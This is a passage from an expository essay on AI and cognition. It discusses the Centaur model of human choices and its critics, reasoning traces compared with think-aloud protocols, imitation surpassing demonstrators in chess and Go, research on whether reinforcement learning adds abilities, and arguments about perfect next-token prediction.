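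Two further results concern Centaur's internal processing. People generally take longer to choose when they are less certain, and Centaur's uncertainty predicted their response times better than the cognitive models' uncertainty did. The team also used brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. They fitted a linear formula to predict activity in each brain region from each model's internal activations, then tested it on held-back scans. Centaur's activations gave more accurate predictions than Llama's, although Centaur had never been trained on brain data.

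In a second set of scans, taken while five people read simple sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013). The main aim was to check whether fine-tuning had damaged the match in an unrelated setting. The result suggests it had not, but it is weak support for any stronger claim.

### Prediction and explanation

Binz and colleagues hope that Centaur will lead to a unified theory of cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) think it leads away from one, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Their main argument is that a theory has to rule things out. No serious theory of memory allows a memory to become easier to retrieve the longer it goes unused, or lets people remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it, so its success doesn't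 explain why human memory shows neither.

Critics of Centaur also object that the model has about 7,000 times as many parameters as there are choices in the data. This overstates the problem, because fine-tuning adjusted only about 105 million weights, or about ten per choice, and Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data. The objection that Centaur explains nothing doesn't depend on the number of parameters, since a model can generalise well without anyone understanding how it does so.

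The *Nature* article's partial answer is that a good predictor can help people find explanations. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The team used DeepSeek's R1 to generate an explanation of the choices, which was that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The team turned this explanation into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted but the formula did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.

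So the team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. On a standard measure of fit where lower is better, the score fell from 181.7 to 71.7, about level with Centaur's 72.5. The new formula is an explanation that psychologists can test. The team used Centaur to find which choices were predictable, but had to work out the reasons themselves.

The claims made for the model have softened. The 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, introduced it as "the first foundation model of human cognition", while the published article calls it "a foundation model". The article also leaves it to future research to turn the model into a theory.

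### Whether Centaur does the same task as people

Centaur may be able to predict choices without using the instructions much. If a participant has pressed the left button in nine of the last ten rounds, left is a good guess for the next round whatever the game is about. Fine-tuning reinforced use of the instructions only where it improved such guesses. The new-story test doesn't rule this out, because it replaced the spaceships with magic carpets but kept the same pattern of choices and rewards.

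The runs in which Centaur played by itself are better evidence, since it had no participant's choices to copy. But the two-option reward task was in its training data, so it could have recognised the format. A direct test would reverse the instructions, for example by asking for as few points as possible, and check whether Centaur's predictions change as people's choices do.

Orr and colleagues raise a related problem. In one task, participants see signals and must quickly press a button for some and hold back for others, whereas Centaur reads a written account of the session. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given people this text version. Until someone does, Centaur's behaviour can only be compared with that of people doing a different task.

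Centaur could also have abilities that no person has. People can repeat only a short string of digits after hearing it once, whereas a transformer can use every token in its input, and Centaur's training documents ran to about 32,000 tokens. Fine-tuning can teach Centaur to fail where the participants failed, but its design doesn't impose the human memory limit, so it might outperform people on lists unlike those in the training data.

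Binz and colleagues show that Centaur shares one human weakness. In a set of economic games, its accuracy was 64% when predicting human players' choices but only 35% for those of an artificial player with matching statistics. People in the original study showed the same pattern. This makes it less likely that Centaur is simply good at everything. The shared weakness could still have different causes, because Centaur learned from human data and people have lived among other people.

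### Functional and structural tests

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, distinguish functional models, which reproduce what a natural system does, from structural models, which also respect constraints on how the system does it. They illustrate the difference with an aeroplane, which flies but whose engines tell us little about how a bird flies. They accept that the difference is one of degree, since a model that matched a person in every respect would be another person. They use the term *ascription fallacy* for the mistake of concluding from human-level output that human-like machinery produced it.

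On the two-step task, other language models that were given a description of the task but not fine-tuned on it came close to Centaur's fit to human behaviour, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without task-specific fine-tuning could also agree closely with the brain scans.

These results weaken the case that training on human choices gave Centaur something distinctively human, but they don't show that the other models work unlike people. Da Pelo and colleagues draw that conclusion from their account of which structures matter.

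The brain data are the closest the *Nature* article comes to structural evidence, but Da Pelo and colleagues regard them as ambiguous. A participant's brain responds to winning treasure, and a model that predicts her next choice must also track her winnings. A formula linking the model to her brain activity could therefore succeed even if the brain and the model used that information differently. To show a shared process, researchers would need interventions like those on the Othello network, or an adaptation test, such as the inductive bias probe, with people and the model facing the same new task.

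### Comparing reasoning traces with people thinking aloud

Psychologists have long studied problem solving by asking people to think aloud as they work. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares recordings of this kind with the written reasoning of language models. It lists 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a step and judging one's own knowledge. It then uses GPT-4.1 to mark where each element appears in 192,212 traces, about 170,000 of which came from 16 text models.

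The comparison with people used a much smaller set of 30 problems that required no expertise. Ten were story problems with definite answers, ten required a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases. People recruited online produced 1,346 recordings, and fifteen of the models produced one trace for each problem.

One problem concerned a friend who is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer messages. In the paper's example, the person and the model, Olmo-3-7B, both attributed the problem to different communication styles. The person talked about why quick replies mattered to her and whether the friendship met her needs. The model wrote more than twice as much and analysed the situation from outside, as something "the user described".

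Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, but people and models differed in how often and when they used them. The table gives average scores, adjusted for length, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

| Element | People, correct answers | People, wrong answers | Models, correct answers | Models, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
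| Steps in sequence | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.89 | 1.56 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

When people got a wrong answer, their reasoning tended to become incoherent. The models' reasoning stayed almost as coherent as when they were right, and the clearest sign of failure was that they checked their work less. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that language models produce consistent text by default, which can hide mistakes from readers of the trace. One would expect this from training that rewards plausible next words whether or not the argument is sound.

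Comparisons of all the human traces with all the model traces need more care, because some of the apparent difference comes from the models answering correctly more often. Judging from the averages, about four in ten human answers were correct, compared with about eight in ten model answers. The models scored 67% higher than people overall for putting steps in sequence, but only 26% higher among correct answers. People scored higher overall for judging their own knowledge and abilities, but the models scored slightly higher among correct answers.

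On the open-ended problems, people considered their goals and the limits of their knowledge slightly more than on the story problems, while models considered both less. Models also checked their work much less, whereas people checked about as much. Kargupta and colleagues link this to reinforcement learning on questions with verifiable answers, which gives models practice in checking only where an answer can be recomputed. Six of the fifteen models learned by copying R1's traces, so they may have picked up the habit from R1.

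Across the large collection of traces, models most often began by deriving consequences, but the pattern most strongly linked to success on the two problem types examined in detail began by picking out the relevant facts. On the 30 shared problems, the successful patterns of people and models had five of their seven elements in common. Written advice based on the successful patterns raised the scores of the five most capable models from 59.0% to 64.3%, with a gain of about 19 percentage points on dilemmas, but lowered those of the five weakest by 3.6 points. The stronger models could evidently reason in these ways when told to, but often didn't unprompted.

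These comparisons are between what people say and what models write while working on a problem, and neither is a full record of the thinking behind it. People leave well-practised steps unsaid, and a model may not use what it writes. Kargupta and colleagues propose corruption tests that alter one kind of element in a model's written reasoning at a time, such as its checks, but there is no equally simple way to edit a person's thoughts halfway through a problem.

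Other researchers compare traces with theories of human problem solving instead of with people. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) describes work that sorts each step of a trace into stages from a theory of mathematical problem solving, such as reading, planning, exploring and verifying. Different reasoning models move through these stages in a similar pattern, but people solving the same problems might follow a different one.

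### When observers know that a machine did it

People who commit the ascription fallacy credit a machine with too much. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, warns of the opposite error. An observer assumes that some kind of being cannot be intelligent. When the being does something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, the observer reclassifies it as imitation, which preserves the assumption.

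Gilestro finds the pattern well before computers, in the eighteenth-century reception of the poet Phillis Wheatley, who was enslaved in Boston. He also finds it in research on animals. In one experiment, bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar water by watching a demonstrator. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the one they had seen moved. They had copied the result and improved on the method, yet he reports that sceptics still attribute such findings to simple reflexes.

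To separate reasonable doubt from prejudice, he asks sceptics what a machine would have to do to change their minds. The answer must describe a test that someone could run and that applies equally to people and animals, and the sceptic must commit to it before seeing the results. A demand for "genuine understanding" fails if nobody can say how to detect it.

Centaur's critics do fairly well by this standard. Orr and colleagues judge Centaur against twelve criteria that go back to the psychologist Allen Newell, who died in 1992. Some of these are easy to test, such as whether a system learns from its environment. Gilestro treats objections to *how* a machine works as a warning sign only when critics use them to dismiss every success. Such objections are central when the standard is process, not competence. Gilestro defends only a claim about competence, mainly for language-model systems with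 tools, memory and feedback, and hardly at all for base models.

His historical cases show that people have made this mistake, but not how often they make it about language models. A direct test would give judges the same reasoning, labelled as a person's for some and a machine's for others. A lower rating for the machine would not always be prejudice, though. Someone who discovers that a conversation came from Block's table is right to think the speaker less intelligent. A correct answer is also poor evidence of ability if the solution was in the training data, just as it is if a student saw the exam paper in advance. Judges are biased if they discount the machine's answer without checking for this, but give the student the benefit of the doubt.

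## How an imitator can surpass its demonstrators, and what reinforcement learning adds

A system that learns only by copying people can outperform every one of them, even though behaviour cloning rewards it for matching them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the chess games of weak players, and some of the models played much better than any of those players. The researchers attribute this to the model copying many people at once, whose mistakes can cancel out.

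### How averaging removes mistakes

Suppose that, in a certain position, players find the best move 40% of the time and make each of three different errors 20% of the time. A perfect imitator assigns the same probabilities to these moves. If it picks moves at random with those probabilities, it also finds the best move 40% of the time, but if it always plays the most probable move, it finds the best move every time.

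Developers can choose anything between these two by setting the *temperature*, τ. If p(a) is the model's original probability for move a, the usual formula is

probability of a at temperature τ = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(a′)^(1/τ), summed over all moves a′

| Temperature | Best move | The three errors together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

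A low temperature does harm if the players' most common move is a mistake. If half of them make the same mistake and only 40% find the best move, the mistake is the model's most probable move. At a temperature near zero, the model makes that mistake every time and so plays worse than the people it copied.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their imitator cannot beat its best demonstrator when it samples moves at a temperature of 1. If every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect imitator's expected score is the average of the players' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. To surpass the best player, the model has to choose moves in different proportions from the human players.

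A low temperature also removes the random slips of a single demonstrator, though not a mistake she always makes. With several players, the model can learn the best move even if most of them don't understand the position. Suppose each of ten players understands a different one of ten kinds of position and picks at random among four moves in the rest. In any position, one player is certain to find the best move and the other nine each find it a quarter of the time. The model gives the best move a probability of 32.5% and each wrong move 22.5%, so its most probable move is always right, although each player is right only about a third of the time.

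### The chess experiment

The training games came from a collection of about a billion on the website Lichess. Zhang and colleagues capped the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500 and trained a model with 50 million weights under each cap. The training text contained only each game's moves and result, not the rules. To rate each model, the team had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

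At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained under the 1000 and 1300 caps both played at a rating of around 1500. The 1000-cap model was roughly 450 points above the strongest players it had learned from, a lead that would normally let it score about 93% against them. Neither model played above its cap at a temperature of 1. The model trained under the 1500 cap did not surpass its players at any temperature.

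Lowering the temperature helped most in a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, it raised the first model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than five in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move in 30% of positions, up from 23%. It still usually missed the best move, so its gain probably came largely from avoiding blunders.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure under the 1500 cap to a lack of diversity. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' choices varied less as the cap rose. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Common positions are mostly openings and endgames, so the measure leaves out much of the game. No model got far beyond 1500, so the failure might instead reflect the limit of a small network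 that has to keep track of the board from text. Training a larger network on the same games would help to separate the two explanations.

Averaging of this kind removes errors. Zhang and colleagues say it is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert's reach, and in the examples above the best move was always one that people already played.

### Combining what different people know

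A chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law because it learned from cryptographers and lawyers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from averaging out people's errors, which doesn't help if most people share the same misconception about cryptography. The model can still do well if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it.

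For example, suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, an exact imitator is right on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of questions in both subjects, so it beats both of them overall, even at a temperature of 1. If they wrote equally about both subjects, it would be right 60% of the time, and if each wrote 80% of the text on the other's subject, it would be right 42% of the time.

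Abreu and colleagues tested these effects with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a fine-tuned GPT-2 answered over 80% of the questions correctly. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, as long as they wrote mainly about the facts they knew.

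Questions are harder to answer when no single expert knows the answer. For example, a question might ask for the mayor of a composer's home town when one expert knows which town the composer came from and another knows who its mayor is. Abreu and colleagues trained a Llama model with a billion weights on the separate facts, along with 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both facts. The model recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, but it correctly answered only 34% of the questions that joined facts from different experts. A shortcut based on which names occur together would have scored 20%. Rewording the training text in more ways raised the model's score to 37%.

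Letting the model write down the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, raised the score to over 60%. This split a question that no expert could answer into two that could each be answered by some expert. These experiments are evidence that imitation can produce answers that no demonstrator had, but the model was combining facts it had learned from the demonstrators. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme does not cover discovering a new skill.

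### AlphaGo Zero

Writing out an intermediate step is one way to spend more computation on an answer. Game programs do the same by searching through possible continuations before they move, and the best-known example comes from Go, in which two players compete for territory on a 19 × 19 board. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Its training began with the imitation of human experts and continued with reinforcement learning. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. It learned as follows:

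1. A network with random weights takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win.
2. A search uses the network to explore likely continuations, with 1,600 simulations per move, and produces improved move probabilities.
3. The program plays against itself with these improved probabilities and records the winner.
4. The network trains to reproduce the search's probabilities and to predict the winner.
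5. The process repeats from step 2 with the updated network, which makes the next search stronger.

The training loss for one position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is 1 if the player to move won and −1 if not, v is the network's forecast, π(a) and p(a) are the probabilities that the search and the network give to move a, and the last term penalises large weights θ. The middle term is the log-loss of behaviour cloning. AlphaGo Zero therefore imitates too, but its demonstrator is its own search, which improves as the network does. A fixed collection of human games cannot improve in this way.

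For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It chose the same move as human professionals in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days matched the professionals in 51.3% of positions, still less often than the human-trained network. The self-taught network was also better at predicting who won the professionals' games, according to the paper's table of errors (0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network), although a sentence in the text says the opposite.

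So predicting people's moves more accurately did not make a program stronger, at least at this level of play. But learning from people did not in itself prevent strong play. AlphaGo Master, which combined human data with the new training method, won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. AlphaGo Zero later beat it 89 to 11. Continuing with reinforcement learning gives a program a way to discover that an unpopular move is better, which imitation alone does not.

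Search during play also made a large difference. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, but 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without searching. A 200-point lead already means winning about 75% of games, so the network without search would have almost no chance against the same network with search.

Go suits this method unusually well because the program can simulate any continuation exactly and the rules determine who has won. Even when two players move at random, one of them wins, so training always has successes to learn from. A language model produces such successes only after it has been trained by imitation.

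### Measuring whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

AlphaGo Zero discovered sequences of moves that professionals did not know. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning does anything comparable for language models. Yue, Chen and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that training on problems with checkable answers mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve.

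Their evidence uses a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 18% and a pass@256 of 99.4%. In practice, researchers don't know the true success rate, so they estimate pass@k by sampling n answers, counting the correct ones, and calculating the chance that k answers picked at random from the n would include at least one correct answer.

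Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time, as in this example with two problems:

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. The next table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of its training.

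| Steps of reinforcement learning | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also listed which of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, each model could solve when given many attempts. The base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one section of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

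Lucky guesses inflate pass@k in mathematics. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess, then read the solutions to the hardest ones the models had solved. They checked six problems that the base model had solved and found valid reasoning for five. The same trend appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole result, though they read only a small sample.

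Imitation had the opposite effect in their experiments. A model trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek's R1 did better than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. Imitation can therefore pass on new abilities to a student, but it doesn't explain how the teacher acquired them. R1 owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning.

### Why hard problems can teach nothing

A common algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why it can have no effect on the problems a model most needs to learn. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

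advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a tiny constant)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would get a success in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

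Cai and colleagues responded by adding imitation. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain is not evidence that reinforcement learning can find missing steps unaided, because the teacher's solutions had shown the models some of them.

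Other results from 2026 also support Yue and colleagues' view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. After a short training run, much of the apparent improvement came from putting answers in the required format, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when answers were graded without regard to format.

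*Select and Improve* (2026) shows how a model could improve a lot without learning a new method. A model that had imitated both forward and backward reasoning chose between them at random and got about 80% of answers right, because each method suited only some problems. Reinforcement learning taught it which method to use, and its accuracy became nearly perfect.

### Building new procedures out of old steps

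There is also evidence on the other side. *ProRL* (2025) argues that longer reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that their base models fail to solve in many attempts. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe built a test in which they could inspect every step.

Their small transformer first learned to rewrite strings of letters by simple rules. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". It then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going from "bae" straight to "a". The training data contained no shortcuts, and the reward depended on the final letter and the format, not on whether the steps were valid.

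Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 difficult problems within 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at even the hardest levels within 16 attempts. During training, the model first got better at applying single rules, then discovered valid shortcuts and used them repeatedly.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a purely imitative method that trains the model on its own successful attempts. The imitative method improved faster at first and then stalled. Suppose four of ten attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and five of the six failures. The imitative method copies the whole successful attempt, including the shortcut. GRPO discourages the shortcut because it appears more often in the failures. The imitative method's flaw resembles the earlier problem with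 reasoning traces, where imitation gives filler the same weight as the steps that matter.

The team found a similar result when Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplified logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts beforehand. It could also apply the new shortcuts to variables it had not practised on.

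These shortcuts are new to the model, but they combine steps it already had. With a larger token limit, the original model could in principle have solved the same string problems one rule at a time. Someone who counts only new elementary steps as new abilities can accept the result and still agree with Yue and colleagues. That standard seems too strict, because much of what a person gains from practicing algebra is also the ability to do several familiar steps at once.

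Pass@k cannot settle what should count as new because, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a base model would eventually write any answer given enough attempts. Researchers stop at 256 or 1,024 attempts because of limited computing budgets. A model that fails all 1,024 may still succeed on up to about 0.3% of attempts.

Greater reliability can also let a model complete long tasks that it almost always failed before, even if it could already do each stage some of the time. If a project has ten stages and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the whole project 0.6% of the time. If training raises its success rate at each stage to 95%, it completes the project 60% of the time.

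### A few decisions in each solution

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that sharpening a base model's probabilities, for example by lowering the temperature, did not match the gains from reinforcement learning. It should have matched them if reinforcement learning only makes likely answers likelier. The paper tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems, on which reinforcement learning had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. A sampling method that favours whole answers with a high probability under the base model brought no consistent gain. Always taking the most probable token helped somewhat on two of the four years of problems, but still fell well short of the trained model.

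The team then let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models ranked different tokens first. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the full gain, although only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

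Reinforcement learning changed more than the 4% figure suggests. In this experiment, 4% of an average solution is about 250 tokens, and each one influences everything the base model writes afterwards. When the team kept the same opening but used the base model's own preferred token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Similarly, a weak chess player who received a grandmaster's advice on 4% of moves, or once or twice a game, might win many more games if the advice came at the right moments, but the skill in those moves would still be the grandmaster's.

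The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. Within 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can make some solutions harder to reach, and suggests that the loss is avoidable. But the method is impractical for ordinary use because it must run both models at every token.

These studies suggest that reinforcement learning mainly selects and strengthens skills the model learned by imitation, and that under suitable conditions it can combine them into procedures the base model almost never produced. All of the studies used models far smaller than frontier models, and most of the training runs were short.

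### Frontier systems in late 2026

The strongest systems now solve mathematical problems that few people can. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reported OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

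ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with rules it has not seen before, using interactive environments that people can solve in every case. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input. The same model got both scores on the same day, so the 37-point gap comes from the surrounding software.

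Results in open-ended research are weaker. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Software can check a proof automatically, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a research question is worth asking or an analysis is sound, so these tasks provide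 a weaker training signal for reinforcement learning.

None of these successes can be credited to imitation alone. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to train its latest models, and the systems can write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Proof checkers catch errors that the model misses, and the ARC results show how much the software around a model can contribute. Imitation may still have been important, since the reinforcement learning started from a model that had already learned from human text. To separate the contributions, a developer would have to test the base model and the finished model with the same problems, software and number of attempts, as Yue and colleagues did with much smaller models.

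## Whether predicting people perfectly would require thinking like them

One well-known argument about how far imitation alone could lead considers a model that predicts what people write as well as anything could. It goes like this:

1. What people write depends on what they know, think and want.
2. To reach the lowest possible prediction loss, a model has to use every regularity in their writing, including those that come from their thinking.
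3. More data and computation bring models closer to that minimum.
4. A good enough predictor therefore has to do the equivalent of human thinking.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended this line of thought in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He gave the example of a model that reads a detective novel with a complicated plot and has to predict the culprit's name when the detective announces it on the last page. To do this well, he suggested, the model has to understand the story. He called text a projection of the world, and said that a model recovers more detail about the world, including people's hopes and motivations, as its predictions improve.

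He also had some evidence. Before GPT-1, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its units came to track whether the review was favourable. Models trained only on text also represent red as more similar to orange than to blue.

However, a reader can rule out some suspects in a detective novel without using the clues. The man the police arrest in chapter two, for example, is rarely guilty. If conventions like this narrow ten equally likely suspects to three, the loss on the name falls from 2.30 to 1.10, and only the remaining 1.10 depends on the clues.

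### What the lowest possible loss leaves out

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard way to split the loss into two parts:

loss = H(Y | X) + average over X of KL(P ‖ Q)

Here X is the text so far, Y is the next token, P gives the true probabilities of Y after X, and Q gives the model's. The *entropy* H(Y | X) is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The *divergence* KL(P ‖ Q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match.

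Suppose that after the words "While the tea steeps," 70% of writers add the milk and 30% wait. The entropy is 0.61 *nats*, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. A model that gives each option 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats, which training can reduce to 0.61 at best, by removing the 0.08 that is divergence.

More context can lower the entropy itself. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that conditioning on more data never increases it. If an earlier line says that the tea-maker is late for work, perhaps 95% of writers have her add the milk at once, and the entropy falls to 0.20. The argument is strongest here, because a model can benefit from that line only if it connects being late with skipping a wait, which is a fact about people. But if she was late and never mentioned it, the uncertainty caused by her hurry remains part of the entropy,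 and a perfect predictor doesn't need to know that she was hurrying.

Sutskever made a bolder claim in 2023, when Patel asked him whether next-token prediction could only match human performance. He answered that someone could ask a smart enough model what a person of great insight and ability would do, and that the model might extrapolate from ordinary people even if no such person exists. It might, but the loss does not measure how well it would do so. The loss is averaged only over text that people produce, and no such person wrote any of it, so two models with equally perfect losses could give different answers.

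The regularities in human writing include people's mistakes. Beren Millidge (2025), in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience*, argues that improving a model's predictions at first also brings it closer to the truth, but that past some point it only improves the model's account of what people get wrong. A perfect predictor of health forums would reproduce every popular myth about colds exactly as often as it appears there. It might well represent the truth too, since that helps to predict what doctors write, but the training loss doesn't favor the truth when the text so far reads as if its writer believes the myth.

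### When predicting is harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a model of human text can be cleverer than the people who wrote the text. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Someone can write an entry by picking 89 and 97, multiplying them and putting the product, 8,633, in front. A model predicting the entry from left to right gets 8,633 first, so it has to factor that number to predict the primes.

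If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still write the entry almost instantly, but no publicly known method could factor the product in any practical time. The product determines the primes, so their entropy given the product is zero if the smaller one always comes first. A model that can't factor the product and spreads its probability evenly over all 300-digit primes has a loss of about 684 nats on the first prime.

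Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary cases in which predicting text is harder than writing it. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A writer may spend hours on a passage, while the network has to predict each token using a fixed number of layers. Predicting which mistake someone will make is also harder than making it.

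Readers objected that the difficulty of a training task doesn't tell us how well a model will perform it. The factoring example supports this objection, because the task has a perfect solution that training won't find. One commenter suggested a modest reading, which Yudkowsky accepted, that predicting people is harder than being a person in the way that playing chess perfectly is harder than playing it as well as people do. On that reading, training still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level. This removes one reason to expect models to stop at that level, but it doesn't show that they will reach it.

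### How much of the thinking a predictor has to recover

Different lines of thought can produce the same text. To add 17 and 28, one pupil adds the units and carries 1, while another adds 17 to 30 and takes away 2. Both write 45, so a predictor doesn't need to represent either method to predict a page of correct answers. But if the first pupil forgets to carry, she writes 35, and if the second forgets to subtract, he writes 47. A perfect predictor has to give each mistake the right probability, and has to make 47 more likely if the pupil made a similar mistake a few lines earlier. So it needs some information about how pupils add, but only as much as their writing reveals.

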